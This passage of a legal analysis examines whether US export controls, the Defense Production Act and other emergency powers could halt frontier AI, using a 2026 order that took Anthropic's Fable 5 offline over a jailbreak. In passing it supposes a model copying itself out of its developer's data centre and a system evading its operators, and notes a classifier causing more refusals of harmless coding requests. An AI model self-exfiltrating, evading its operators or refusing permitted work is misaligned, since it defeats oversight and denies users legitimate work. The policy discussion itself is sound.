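Anthropic sent technical staff to Washington over the weekend and held virtual meetings with officials every day. On 26 June Lutnick wrote again, allowing Anthropic to give Mythos 5 to a list of trusted organisations without a licence, according to Axios' *Commerce Department greenlights limited return of Anthropic's Mythos* (2026). About 100 American institutions regained access, and their foreign employees and Anthropic's could use the model too. Fable 5 stayed offline. Cyber Security News' *U.S. Lifts Export Controls on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5* (2026) reports that a third letter, on 30 June, withdrew the licence requirement for both models. Fable 5 returned worldwide the next day.

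In the meantime Anthropic had trained a new classifier, which it says blocks the Amazon technique in more than 99% of cases. The price is that Fable 5 now refuses more harmless requests in routine coding. Anthropic also promised the government several things for the future:

- earlier access to its most capable models and their safeguards, with Anthropic staff working alongside the government's testers
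- quick warnings about serious jailbreaks
- computing power for government testing and research
- help in writing a voluntary standard for the whole industry

According to Fortune (2026), Lutnick wrote on X that the government had spent two weeks making sure that Fable had "alignment" with US interests. In his June letters, he mentioned progress and a commitment to work on "protocols and standards", but didn't say what they were. Other developers could not learn from the post or the letters which jailbreaks would bring a letter or what would get one withdrawn.

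The formal remedy was to apply for a licence. BIS took an average of 62 days to process an application in 2025, more than three times as long as the whole dispute lasted.

### The law behind the letter

The order combined several pieces of export law, most of which Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026) sets out:

1. Lutnick cited a clause of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 that allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security.
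2. He sent the order as an "is informed" letter, which takes effect at once. He used a provision for cases with an unacceptable risk that the item will reach military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia. Kessler told Congress that such a letter doesn't need the State, Defense and Energy departments to sign off.
3. Under the deemed-export rule, Lutnick could restrict a French engineer in San Francisco as well as one in Paris. Citizens and permanent residents don't count as foreign persons.
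4. Anthropic had no reliable way to check its users' nationality in real time. The only way to be sure of obeying was to shut out everybody.

BIS had used such letters before, mostly to stop shipments of chips and chipmaking equipment to China. HSF Kramer (2026), a law firm, notes that Nvidia received one in 2025. Those letters covered particular products going to particular places. Mayer Brown finds no precedent for using the military-intelligence provision, which is tied to a short list of countries, to require a licence for every foreign person. In a letter published by the Office of Rep. Liccardo (2026), four members of the House, two from each party, asked Lutnick what the factual basis was for the supposed intelligence risk and whether he had followed the interagency and public-notice process that the Act requires before the government identifies an emerging technology.

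Step 4 happened because Anthropic could not tell which of its users were American. If it had been able to, Americans in the US could lawfully have kept using Fable 5 throughout. HSF Kramer points out that the company has since changed its privacy policy to allow it to collect citizenship data. A developer that checks citizenship could respond to the next letter by cutting off only foreigners, which would make the letter a much weaker way of stopping a model.

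Requests from business customers would still be hard to sort by nationality. Many of these customers reach a model through an API, a connection that lets one program send requests to another. Greenberg Traurig warns that a company's internal tools and autonomous agents may pass on requests from foreign staff who never log in to the model. Sorting those requests would take longer than an evening, so a sudden order might again lead to more being taken offline than the order legally required.

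### Is using a model an export?

A Fable 5 user sends a request to a data centre and receives text, while the model stays in the data centre. In advisory opinions in 2009, 2011 and 2014, BIS held that remote use of software on an American server is not an export so long as the user can't download the code and receives no controlled technology. Cloud companies have relied on these opinions ever since.

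Harvard Law Review's *Is Access to Fable an Export?* finds the government's position a considerable stretch. A deemed export requires a "release" of technology or source code. BIS explained in a 2016 rule that potential access to technology is not a release, because it does not reveal the technology. A person chatting with Fable 5 does not see its weights or source code.

The government would most likely reply that enough access to a model could gradually reveal the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks the model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. Anthropic has itself complained that Chinese developers do this. But the deemed-export rule already excludes object code, the runnable form into which a computer converts programmers' source code. Engineers can laboriously work backwards from object code to something like the source. If that risk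 doesn't make sharing object code a deemed export, the risk of distillation probably doesn't make access to a model one either.

Rozenshtein (2026), in *A Kill Switch for Frontier AI*, considers the legal framework at least plausible on its face and separates the things that the government might be trying to control:

| Object of control | Whom it would stop | Legal footing |
|---|---|---|
| The model's weights | Foreign staff who handle them, and anyone moving them abroad | The cleanest fit, since the weights are the technology |
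| Dangerous outputs, such as working attack code | Foreign users who ask for them | Arguable, since the rules cover information necessary to develop or use controlled items |
| Any use of the model | Every foreign user | Doubtful, since remote use has not traditionally counted as an export |

Lutnick applied the order to any use of the model, the broadest option. Rozenshtein thinks Lutnick would have to justify that breadth as a precaution, by arguing that Anthropic's safeguards were too weak to block the dangerous outputs. That argument returns to the disputed jailbreak.

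A bill before Congress would settle much of this. The House passed the Remote Access Security Act by 369 votes to 22 on 12 January 2026, according to Crowell & Moring (2026). The bill would let BIS control "remote access" as well as exports, re-exports and transfers within a foreign country. Freshfields' *Remote Access or Remote Possibility?* (2026) explains that the definition covers only a foreign person's use of a controlled item over a network from somewhere other than the item's location. The Senate had not voted on the bill by the end of July.

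The bill's sponsors mainly want to stop Chinese companies from renting American chips. The final text will determine whether it also covers models. The House version applies to "items", which in export law include software and technology. *Remote Access Security Act (RASA)*, a brief from the think tank IAPS, criticises the Senate version for defining cloud infrastructure too narrowly. Opponents of the June order have cited the bill as evidence that BIS lacked the power to issue the order, because Congress would hardly need to grant BIS a power it already had. The argument has some force, though legislators sometimes pass laws to remove doubt about existing powers.

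BIS's actions since June suggest that it shares the doubt. In November it restricted Chinese use of foreign data centres by requiring licences for the chips going into them, so it did not have to claim that renting out those chips is an export. *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities* concludes that the agency narrowed its old position on remote use without overturning it.

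A court seems unlikely to rule on the order soon. Anthropic never sued. The Next Web (2026) reports that Legion LegalTech, an American company with employees in Canada, sued on 23 June to have the order set aside. The Commerce Department lifted the controls a week later, which probably left little for a judge to stop, and no ruling appears to have followed.

### Control of the weights

Weights are the part of a model most like an ordinary export, because a copy fits on a few hard drives and whoever has one can run the model on any suitable cluster. The AI Diffusion Rule set chip quotas and also put the weights of certain advanced models on the control list. Lutnick's department removed that entry along with most of the rule in November 2026, as Morrison Foerster notes. This ended the only standing control on the model itself, five months after Lutnick had treated mere use of a model as an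 export.

Even after the deletion, BIS could send a developer another letter, this time about weights, and be on firmer legal ground than in June. Mayer Brown also mentions a holding category in the regulations. BIS could use it to list models above a stated technical level while it worked out a permanent rule, so every developer would know the threshold.

In a halt, a control on weights could stop a company from moving a finished model to a data centre abroad, out of reach of American inspectors. It could also slow training. Foreign researchers at American developers work directly with weights and source code, so the deemed-export rule clearly applies to them. If BIS refused licences for those employees, a developer would immediately lose part of its research staff, though its American staff could keep working.

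This would be a crude way to slow AI down. Rozenshtein points out that the excluded researchers might include those a company needs to fix the problem that worries the government. Kahn (2026), in *Anthropic disables Fable and Mythos AI models*, reports that Gary Marcus, a critic of the AI industry, expected even the June order to drive Chinese-born researchers home. They would take their knowledge to developers that BIS has no power over.

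### How far a letter could go in a halt

The June order was most impressive for its speed. Lutnick took a product away from hundreds of millions of people between a Friday afternoon and midnight, whereas Biden's officials had needed 88 days to send a questionnaire to a few companies. He needed neither inspectors nor a new statute. BIS estimated in 2024 that at most 15 companies were above its proposed reporting thresholds, so a President could try to take American frontier models offline by sending about 15 letters.

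But the letter covered only access to two finished models. Anthropic could continue all its training runs, and its American employees could lawfully use Mythos 5 to help build its successor, because an American employee's work in an American office is not an export. People who fear a feedback loop in AI research worry about this kind of internal use.

The letter also worked partly because Anthropic obeyed at once. The company was preparing to go public and wanted a quick settlement, and it could tolerate a few weeks offline. A developer facing a halt meant to last for years would have far more reason to go to court, where it could use every objection the lawyers raised in June.

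It is also unclear what level of danger the order was meant to prevent. Anthropic argued that if officials treated every narrow jailbreak this way, they would "essentially halt all new model deployments" across the industry. Dean Ball, who briefly served in the Trump administration, speculated that safety-minded people might be glad of the order because it could slow AI down. But the order is a poor foundation for a lasting ban, because the government withdrew its objection as soon as one jailbreak technique stopped working, even though the model was as capable on 1 July as it had been on 12 June.

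BIS is not publicly known to have sent such a letter to any other model developer since, but this is weak evidence that it hasn't, because it sends these letters privately. Officials have used the threat of one. In late June they asked OpenAI to release GPT-5.6 to a small group of vetted partners first, and OpenAI agreed without a letter. Kessler told Congress that companies now know BIS has "tools at our disposal" if they don't follow the voluntary route. The example of Anthropic may be enough to make other developers delay a release by a few weeks.

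### Favouritism and the cost to allies

Many observers suspected that Anthropic's politics mattered more than its model. According to Axios' *Judge blocks Pentagon's Anthropic blacklist* (2026), the Pentagon had blacklisted the company in March after a contract dispute, and a federal judge struck down the decision in August for violating Anthropic's constitutional rights. Rozenshtein noted reports that the government had no plans to restrict other models with similar cyber abilities. The R Street Institute, a free-market think tank, objected to using export controls selectively against a disfavoured firm, and argued that the order in effect imposed the mandatory preclearance that Trump had just disclaimed.

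The request to OpenAI two weeks later counts somewhat against this suspicion, since it suggests officials were nervous about cyber capability in general. Anthropic had also spent months telling the public how dangerous Mythos was. One security researcher remarked that a company that calls its product a munition will eventually be believed. Still, Anthropic was threatened with prosecution while OpenAI received only a request, and without a published standard nobody can show that the difference was fair. This would be a serious weakness in a halt, because companies would be more likely to resist an order if they thought the President's friends were exempt.

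Foreign users had no warning. Al Carns, a British MP and former armed forces minister, complained that researchers, companies and hospitals in his country had been testing Fable 5 when a foreign government switched it off. Bruno Retailleau, a French presidential candidate, called the order a wake-up call for nations that depend on others for their technology. An industry source told Axios that global customers would now find it harder to commit to American AI (*Trump's AI export strategy runs into Trump's export controls*, 2026).

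That loss of trust could weaken a future halt. The more the world depends on American models, the more AI use an order from Washington can stop. If European and Asian users move to other suppliers because of the June order, the next order will stop less. The security experts who wrote to the administration thought Chinese models were only months behind the best American ones, and many Chinese models are open-weight, so no US authority can recall them.

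American open-weight models would be just as hard to withdraw, and the export regulations exempt software that is already widely available to the public. BIS would have to act before a developer published the weights, and the developer does not have to announce the date in advance.

### Proposals for a shutdown power

Anthropic accepted that the government should be able to stop its models but objected to how it did so. In an essay published days before the letter, Amodei had argued that the government should have the power to block a model if outside assessment showed unacceptable risks. Forecast International's *Echoes of Export Control Past* (2026) quotes his proposal to limit that power to cyberattacks, biological weapons, loss of control, and automated research that could speed up the other dangers, with protection against favouritism and arbitrary decisions. After the controls ended,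 Anthropic asked again for laws that apply equally to all frontier developers.

Maldonado's *Congress Can Bring Clarity to AI Shutdown Authority* offers the most detailed plan. Officials would first disclose a jailbreak to the developer in confidence and set a deadline for a repair, as already happens with ordinary software flaws. If the repair failed, they could restrict the dangerous function or limit the model to vetted users, and they would shut it down only if those steps were not enough. The developer would get written notice, a chance to respond and a right of appeal. Officials would rate the severity of each jailbreak on a common scale. Anthropic has begun work on such a scale with Amazon, Microsoft and Google, based on how much ability a jailbreak adds, how many kinds of attack it helps with, how easy it is to turn into an attack, and how easy it is to find.

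If this procedure had existed in June, Fable 5 would probably have stayed online while Anthropic trained its new classifier. The procedure suits a flawed safeguard, but it would work very badly for a model that was copying itself out of its developer's data centre, because officials could not wait for a repair deadline to pass. A statute could cover both cases by allowing an immediate order that lapses after a week or two unless the government shows its evidence to a judge.

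Maldonado would also require the government to show, before restricting an American model, that the same capability isn't already available in open-weight or foreign systems. This is sensible for cyberattacks, since attackers would use another model instead, but it could be dangerous when the risk is loss of control. If a Chinese developer released a system that evaded its operators, an American company with a similar system could cite the Chinese one to argue that the government may not switch off the American one.

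Both plans concern the release of finished models. Amodei's plan includes automated research, which comes closest to what supporters of a halt want, but the government would have no deployment to block if a developer kept its model in-house and used it to build the next one. Congress would have to write the power to also cover training and internal use, and neither Anthropic nor Maldonado has asked for that.

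## The Defense Production Act

The Defense Production Act (DPA) applies even to a company that trains a model in Texas with American staff, where export law does little. Congress passed it in September 1950, early in the Korean War, so that the President could direct American industry. The law professor Farber (2026) finds in *Would You Believe That, by Law, Renewables are a National Defense Priority?* that the Act still seems to contemplate "fairly heavy-handed economic control by the government".

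The original Act had seven titles. In 1953 Congress let four of them lapse, including the power to requisition property, according to the budget watchdog Taxpayers for Common Sense. A President therefore can't use the Act to seize a data centre. Three titles remain:

| Title | What the President can do | Could it stop training? |
|---|---|---|
| I | Put government orders first and allocate materials, services and facilities | Perhaps for a while, by moving computing power to other uses |
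| III | Pay companies to produce more | No, but it could pay for equipment that a halt needs |
| VII | Approve voluntary agreements between competitors and demand information | Only at companies that agree to stop |

All three depend on what counts as "national defense". The definition, as the Congressional Research Service quotes it, covers military and energy production, homeland security, stockpiling, space, and "critical infrastructure protection and restoration", among other things. A model that could shut down the power grid fits easily, but one that deceives its developers is harder to fit until it threatens something on the list.

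Presidents have rarely felt confined by the definition. They have used the Act to speed up deliveries of baby formula, and in October 2026 Trump formally determined that shortfalls in energy production put national defence at risk (Jeyaretnam, 2026, *Trump Invokes Defense Production Act to Boost Oil Production*). *The Defense Production Act* (Grabow, 2026), a critique from the libertarian Cato Institute, argues that the Act has become a general-purpose tool for presidents of both parties. Such uses have mostly aimed to increase supply, whereas enforcing a halt would mean using the Act to restrict it.

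### Government orders first

Section 101 of the Act, titled *Priority in contracts and orders* in the U.S. Code, gives the President two powers. The first is to make a company accept a defence order and fill it before its other orders. If the Air Force and a cloud company both order the same chips, the supplier has to fill the Air Force's order first.

A President could try to crowd out training this way, by renting so much computing power for defence that little was left. At $2 an hour per H100, renting 100,000 chips around the clock costs $4.8 million a day, or about $1.75 billion a year. The Pentagon asked for about $30.4 billion in DPA funding for fiscal year 2027, mostly for goods such as missiles, minerals and chemicals. The government could afford to rent a few clusters of this size, but probably not all the computing power of the frontier industry.

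An official would also need a real use for the chips, because the order has to be "necessary or appropriate to promote the national defense". An official who rented a cluster and left it idle would have trouble explaining how that promoted national defense. If the official did use the chips, the developer could keep training on any capacity the order didn't take.

### The Pentagon's threat against Anthropic

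The priority power could also work against a halt. On 24 February 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth gave Anthropic until that Friday to let the Pentagon use its Claude models for any lawful purpose. Anthropic had ruled out their use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous weapons. Hegseth threatened to invoke the DPA or declare the company a risk to the military's supply chain if it refused. Anthropic's CEO, Dario Amodei, pointed out that the threats contradicted each other, since they treated Claude as essential to national security and Anthropic as a danger to it.

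Anthropic refused. Trump told federal agencies to stop using its products, and the Pentagon went ahead with the blacklisting that a judge struck down in August. Hegseth never carried out the DPA threat, so no court has ruled on it.

He would have had a strong legal case if he had only wanted the existing product delivered sooner. It is less clear that he could have made Anthropic drop its two limits. Commerce Department rules let a supplier reject a priority order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale, or if the order is for something it doesn't supply. Anthropic could have argued that the limits were terms of sale and that a Claude retrained without them was a product it had never sold. The government would probably have answered that "terms of sale" means prices and payment dates, and either side could have won.

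Hegseth's threat is worrying for a halt because he aimed it at limits a developer had set for itself. A company that voluntarily stopped training could receive an order to deliver its next model by a set date. It could object that it doesn't supply models that don't exist yet. That objection might be right, but the company would have to contest the order with the Pentagon to find out.

### The strongest case for a halt under Title I

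The second power in section 101 is more promising. The President may "allocate materials, services, and facilities" as he considers necessary or appropriate to promote national defence. The Commerce Department's rules provide for three kinds of allocation order. A set-aside reserves capacity for defence orders that officials expect to place. An allotment fixes the most that anyone may use for a particular purpose. A directive can require a company to stop or reduce production, or to stop using particular materials or facilities. The department evidently thinks the government can use the Act to restrict industrial activity as well as to require it.

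The President must make two further findings before using the Act to "control the general distribution of any material in the civilian market". The first is that the material "is a scarce and critical material essential to the national defense". The second is that defence needs can't otherwise be met without "a significant dislocation of the normal distribution" of the material, large enough to cause "appreciable hardship".

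Suppose that attackers with AI have shut down parts of the power grid. The NSA wants to run existing models on the software of every utility and large bank, to find the remaining flaws before the attackers do. This takes an enormous amount of inference, and the chips that could do it are busy training new models. The President could then proceed as follows:

1. He finds that advanced AI chips are scarce, critical and essential to protecting infrastructure.
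2. He finds that buying enough of them on the open market would leave hospitals and other civilian users without.
3. Commerce issues an allotment that sets the number of chips for training frontier models at zero.
4. It directs the companies to use the freed chips for defensive work.

This would halt frontier training in the United States while it lasted, and Congress wouldn't have to pass anything. In March 2020, Trump made the same kind of scarcity finding for ventilators and protective equipment in a single paragraph of an executive order. The next month, the Federal Emergency Management Agency (FEMA) used the allocation power to stop companies from exporting certain masks and gloves without its approval.

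Officials could allocate three things, and the text treats each differently:

| What they would allocate | Why the text might allow it | Main difficulty |
|---|---|---|
| Chips | They are plainly a material, and shortages are easy to document | An order covering the whole civilian market needs both scarcity findings |
| Data-centre capacity | It is a facility or a service, and the scarcity test mentions only materials | A court could see this as a way around the test |
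| Electricity | A separate clause covers energy supplies | The clause is meant to increase or conserve energy, not to choose what people do with it |

The gap between "material" and "facilities" could help the government. Congress added services to the allocation power in 1991 but left the scarcity test as it was. The government could also argue that an order to 15 developers doesn't control "general distribution" at all, since everyone else could still buy chips. I expect judges to be more receptive to the second argument, because it doesn't require them to treat renting chips as unrelated to the chips themselves.

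The energy clause is narrow. To maximise domestic energy supplies, it lets the President allocate materials, equipment and services that he finds scarce and essential to producing or conserving energy. Officials might use it to send the public grid a gas turbine that a developer had ordered for a data centre's private power plant. That would slow the construction of new sites, but data centres that already have power could keep running.

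### The gold mines of 1942

The closest precedent for using this power to shut down an industry is the closure of US gold mines during the Second World War. In 1942 the United States was short of copper and other metals for weapons, and of the miners and machinery to produce them. On 8 October the War Production Board, which directed wartime industry, issued Limitation Order L-208 to close non-essential gold mines. Owners had seven days to stop breaking new ore and 60 days to end everything except basic upkeep. Some very small mines could stay open.

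The Board had no direct power to move miners from gold to copper. It could control materials and equipment, so it banned the gold mines from using them and expected the miners to look for other work. An order against AI training would work in much the same way. Officials would take away the chips, and the researchers would be free to do something else.

L-208 stayed in force until mid-1945. Several mine owners sued for compensation, and some won in the Court of Claims after Congress passed a special law in 1952 allowing it to hear their cases. The Supreme Court reversed those awards in *United States v. Central Eureka Mining* (1958). It held that the government had not taken the mines, because it had never occupied them, used them or acquired any right to the gold. The Court reasoned that the government had temporarily restricted a wasteful use of scarce equipment and labour, and that war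 imposes far worse losses on people without compensation. Justice Harlan dissented, arguing that ordering a mine to close so that its workers would leave was, in practice, a temporary taking.

The DPA didn't exist yet, so the Board relied on a 1940 priorities law, which Congress had amended in 1941 and again in the Second War Powers Act of 1942. When supplies ran short, that law let the President allocate materials and facilities as he thought necessary or appropriate "in the public interest and to promote the national defense". The law lapsed after the war, but in 1950 Congress put nearly the same words into section 101 of the DPA, leaving out "in the public interest".

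The power behind L-208 passed into the DPA, and officials soon used it in a similar way. In October 1950 the National Production Authority banned the construction of new buildings for amusement, such as bowling alleys, to save materials for defence. In 1953 Congress added the scarcity test and largely ended the government's control over civilian markets. A President who wanted to repeat L-208 today would have the same basic power, but with a tighter limit.

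*Central Eureka* would help the government if developers demanded compensation, although takings law has changed a great deal since 1958. The developers would have one good reply, which is that an AI chip loses most of its value if it sits idle for three years, while gold left in the ground does not.

### Scarcity is the wrong reason

A difference in purpose weakens the allocation argument. L-208 closed the gold mines because the country needed copper, not because anyone thought gold was dangerous. Supporters of an AI halt want to stop training because of what it might produce, and would want to stop it even if chips were plentiful.

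The legal basis for the halt would disappear once the shortage ended. If the NSA finished checking the utilities' software in three months, the companies could ask for their chips back, even if no one had learned to control the next generation of models. New chip factories would also weaken the legal case by easing the shortage.

A wartime ruling supports the same conclusion. In *Steuart & Bro. v. Bowles* (1944), the Supreme Court let the government cut off a fuel dealer who had broken the rationing rules, accepting that the power to allocate a scarce good includes the power to withhold it. But the Court allowed this because the dealer was wasting fuel that the public needed, and it said officials could not use the allocation power simply to punish people. By the same reasoning, a court could uphold an order that moved chips to urgent defensive work and reject one that used a chip shortage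 as an excuse to halt AI development. If the President had just given a speech about losing control of superintelligence, that speech would be the developers' best evidence that the shortage was a pretext.

Other lawyers' objections go further. Mehra argued against Biden's reporting rule on the grounds that the Act exists to secure tangible goods in a crisis, and Ball and Frazier made a similar complaint about compulsory testing. Reporting and testing are much milder duties than a ban. The claim that the Act covers only production seems too strong for Title I, given the restrictions on bowling alleys in 1950 and masks in 2020, but in both cases officials were saving supplies for another use. An order diverting chips during a real emergency would probably survive in court for some months, but an indefinite safety halt would probably fail even before a judge reached the constitutional questions.

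Moving the freed chips from training to inference would let developers run many more copies of today's models. If a developer set those copies to work on AI research, it could speed up the feedback loop that the halt was supposed to stop. Commerce would also have to ban that use and check what the models were doing.

The maximum penalty for wilfully breaking a Title I order is a $10,000 fine and a year in prison, but the government can enforce the order more strongly by asking a court for an injunction. A company that ignored the injunction would face contempt proceedings and possibly much larger fines.

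Section 707 of the Act shields anyone who complies with an order under the Act from liability for resulting damages or penalties, even if a court later finds the order invalid. A developer that stopped training under such an order could therefore defend itself against customers who sued over a late model. Its lawyers might well advise it to comply first and challenge the order later.

### What Title III could buy

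Title III lets the government make loans, guarantee them, promise to buy goods, and subsidise production. It does not let the government order anyone to stop. In October 2026, the Department of Energy's *Energy Department to Use Defense Production Act Funding to Restart American Refinery* (2026) announced up to $150 million for refineries and fuel storage, which is typical of how presidents use Title III. Trump had also used it for natural gas in April. More gas should mean more electricity, and data centres will probably use some of it, so Title III is currently slightly more likely to help AI companies grow than to slow them.

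Defense Production Act money could pay for equipment that a halt would need but that doesn't work well enough yet. Barnett and colleagues' inventory lists much of the hardware for checking chips remotely as Low readiness, and few companies want to develop a device that limits their customers. A promise to buy a million location-reporting chips could change that. Projects above $50 million normally need an act of Congress, but presidents have regularly waived this requirement. Developing reliable hardware would still take years, so the government would have to make the promise well before the emergency.

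If the government owned a large part of an AI developer, it could also press the board to pause. In July 2025 the rare-earths company MP Materials announced that the Pentagon would buy $400 million of its stock under Title III, which put the Pentagon in line to become its largest shareholder. But the same amount would buy less than a tenth of one per cent of an AI developer worth $500 billion.

### A joint pause by the laboratories

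Developers sometimes say that they would slow down if their competitors did too. Antitrust law is an obstacle, because an agreement between competitors to hold back their products closely resembles a cartel. Section 708 of the DPA gives companies a defence against federal and state antitrust suits when they act under a voluntary agreement that the government has approved and actively supervises.

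The procedure in the U.S. Code is fairly elaborate:

1. The President finds a possible "direct threat to the national defense or its preparedness programs".
2. An official whom the Senate has confirmed consults the Attorney General and the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) at least ten days before approaching the companies. The Attorney General has to approve the approach.
3. The companies draft the agreement at meetings that the official chairs. The Justice Department and the FTC attend, the public gets a week's notice, and someone keeps a verbatim transcript. The official can close a meeting for reasons such as secrecy.
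4. The official certifies that the agreement is necessary. The Attorney General must find that no less anticompetitive arrangement would reasonably achieve its purpose.
5. The agreement then runs for up to five years. The government can renew it, or end it at any time.

The first step is easy for a willing President. Trump made this finding for munitions in a memorandum to Hegseth on 11 June 2026, according to The Jerusalem Post's *Donald Trump invokes defense production act, citing limited capacity, supply chains*. A finding about AI would need only different reasons.

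A pause is less certain to qualify. The heading of section 708 refers to "preparedness programs and expansion of production capacity and supply", which sounds like the opposite of a pause, but the operative text is broader and covers agreements "to help provide for the national defense". An agreement not to train models that could cripple the power grid would arguably help protect critical infrastructure, which is part of the Act's definition of national defence. An agreement to stop making something would be new. Past agreements mostly pooled capacity, for example by promising commercial ships to the military in a war or coordinating medical supplies during the COVID-19 pandemic.

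The Attorney General's finding could be the hardest step. Someone will surely propose a weaker alternative, such as shared safety tests or a common limit on release, and the Attorney General would have to explain why it isn't enough. A narrow pause would be easier to defend than a general one. For example, the companies might agree not to start any training run above 10^27 operations for six months while they improved model containment.

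Once those steps are complete, section 708 could give companies a legal defence for a joint pause. The defence also covers the negotiations, provided that the President initiated the agreement. Protecting the talks would itself be useful, because a lawyer at OpenAI or Google might now reasonably tell executives not to discuss a pause with competitors at all. But the companies have to prove that their actions fell within the agreement, and they lose the defence for anything they do after the government ends the agreement.

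Companies don't have to join an agreement under the Act, and the Act doesn't penalize those that leave. If five developers paused, the sixth could gain a lead. The six signatories of the September accord, which include Nvidia, would be a natural starting group. If Nvidia and the big cloud companies joined a pause, they could promise not to supply computing power to anyone who trained above the limit. This would ordinarily look like an illegal boycott, but it might be lawful under an approved agreement. It would put real pressure on companies that stayed out, at least until they found chips elsewhere.

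Such an agreement seems possible within a month or two if the companies are willing, because FEMA already has the necessary rules. An official who had to write new ones would need to take public comments and then wait another 30 days for the rules to take effect. If an event has damaged critical infrastructure, the President can personally allow the official to skip the advance consultation with the Attorney General and the FTC. This is slower than the letter that took Fable 5 offline in an evening, but a pause that the companies helped write should hold up better.

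### A law that keeps expiring

Most of the Act is temporary. Congress has renewed parts of it at least 53 times since 1950, and the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act* (2026) lists at least two lapses in the past 40 years. The first ran from October 1990 to August 1991 and covered the whole Gulf War. The second began when the Act expired on 30 September 2025 and lasted until November. Congress then extended the Act to 30 January 2026 and, in December 2025, to 30 September 2026.

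The latest extension is shorter. The Senate Appropriations Committee's *Division B—Authorizing Extensions* (2026), part of a stopgap bill to fund the government, moved the expiry of the Act's main powers from 30 September to 11 December 2026. The Senate passed the bill 90 to 6, the House passed it 370 to 48, and Trump signed it in early September, according to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*.

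Congress will probably renew the Act's expiring powers, since both parties like having them available. But the 2025 lapse lasted about six weeks, and a cluster of 100,000 H100s can finish a training run of 10^26 operations in 29 days. If a halt had depended on a Title I order, a developer could have started and finished a forbidden run before Congress restored the power. The government can still prosecute offences committed before a lapse, but a run that began during one would not violate any order in force. The survey power in section 705 would lapse too, so officials would lose their best legal means of asking about the run.

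Every renewal would also give opponents of a halt a chance to end it just by delaying the vote. Companies losing money from the halt would have a strong incentive to help them.

Four sections of the Act never expire: the limits on wage and price controls, the protection for companies that obey orders, the rules on voluntary agreements, and the government's review of foreign investments. The energy clause in section 101 also survives, under a separate 1975 law. A joint pause under section 708 could therefore continue after the rest of the Act expired, but an order allocating chips could not.

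### How Congress may narrow Title I

The House Financial Services Committee approved a longer renewal, to September 2031, by 41 votes to 0 in April 2026. Its bill, the House of Representatives' *DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026), would tighten Title I in three ways:

- An order would have to be "necessary" to promote national defence, where the present law also accepts "appropriate".
- The President could control a civilian market only to deal with a national emergency, a natural disaster or a public health emergency that the government had formally declared.
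- Such control could last a year, plus one extension of up to 180 days if the President reported to Congress that it was essential.

The Congressional Research Service says the emergency requirement applies to Title I generally, but the bill places it in the subsection on civilian markets. Ordinary priority orders for the military would therefore probably not need a declared emergency. Hegseth could have threatened Anthropic in the same way had the bill been law.

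The emergency requirement is also a weak barrier, because the President can declare a national emergency himself. The time limit would matter much more. L-208 kept the gold mines closed for about 33 months, nearly twice the 18 months the bill would allow. A President might still gain that time, which would be valuable in a crisis, but the companies would know the end date and could keep buying chips and preparing their next runs.

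The bill narrows compulsory powers but would make voluntary agreements easier. It would delete the ten-day wait and most of the detailed rules for the drafting meetings, including the transcript requirement, though the Attorney General would still have to make the finding about competition. The bill would also send every civil challenge under the Act directly to the federal appeals court in Washington, which could settle a dispute over a halt sooner than a series of lower courts could.

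The bill's future is unclear. No senator had introduced a companion by mid-August. In June, House members proposed an amendment adding its provisions to the annual defence bill (House Rules Committee, 2026). A rival amendment would have extended the existing Act to 2031 without other changes (House Rules Committee, *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119–33*, 2026). For someone planning a halt, the extension would keep the broader allocation power, while the committee's bill would offer a simpler route to a pause that the companies had already agreed to.

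## Other emergency powers and their limits in court

If the Defense Production Act lapsed, or a court read it narrowly, a President who wanted a halt would have five main alternatives. Congress wrote none of the laws behind them with AI training in mind.

| Power | Trigger | What a President could order | Main obstacle |
|---|---|---|---|
| International Emergency Economic Powers Act | A declared emergency over a threat that comes largely from abroad | A ban on dealings with foreign users, investors and chip suppliers | Americans training a model on their own chips may involve no foreigner |
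| Communications Act, section 606 | A proclaimed emergency for radio devices; a war or threat of war for wired networks | Closing or taking over transmitters and network facilities | A data centre is a poor fit for the text |
| Commerce Department rules on foreign technology | A finding that technology from a "foreign adversary" poses an undue or unacceptable risk | A ban on Chinese models in the United States, for example | No power over purely American technology |
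| Federal Power Act | A power shortage or an attack on the grid | Emergency orders about generating and delivering electricity | The order has to protect the grid |
| Government purchasing | None for ordinary contract terms; a national-security finding to exclude a supplier | Safety conditions in contracts, or exclusion | A company can give up government business |

LawAI's short answer was that existing powers could not support a full system for tracking and licensing frontier AI. A temporary halt needs less than that, so some of these powers are still worth considering.

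### Foreign dealings and foreign technology

Presidents use the International Emergency Economic Powers Act (IEEPA) of 1977 more than any other emergency law. LawAI cites a count of 71 emergencies declared since 1976, of which 65 rested mainly or entirely on IEEPA. During an IEEPA emergency, the President can investigate, regulate or prohibit transactions involving a foreign country or its nationals.

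A President could use IEEPA to stop American developers from selling access to their models abroad, or to ban imports of AI chips, most of which come from Taiwan. An import ban would cut off new supplies more directly than refusing Nvidia a licence to send its designs there, although TSMC now makes some chips in Arizona. Neither step would stop a company from training on chips it already has.

The government might try to close that gap by pointing to the developers' foreign shareholders, such as SoftBank, a Japanese company that has invested heavily in OpenAI. IEEPA covers property in which a foreigner has "any interest". In 2002 a federal appeals court let the Treasury freeze an Illinois charity's assets on the ground that foreigners had a beneficial interest in its money. But that charity existed to send money abroad, and a court would probably be reluctant to treat every American company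 with a foreign investor the same way.

Congress also excluded personal communications and "informational materials" from the Act. In 2020 two federal judges blocked Trump's restrictions on TikTok partly because of these exclusions. LawAI finds it unclear whether sending model weights abroad falls within the exception. A chatbot's answers look much more like information than weights do, so courts could block a ban on foreign subscriptions for the same reason.

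In *Learning Resources v. Trump* (February 2026), the Supreme Court ruled 6 to 3 that IEEPA does not authorise tariffs. The Act lets the President "regulate" imports, but the Court held that this does not include taxing them. The Act also lets the President "prohibit" imports, so a President enforcing a halt could still rely on its explicit wording to ban chip imports. Justice Kavanaugh objected in dissent that a President could now block every import from China but not charge a tariff of one dollar. After the ruling, however, a President can no longer expect judges to read the rest of the Act generously just because of a declared emergency.

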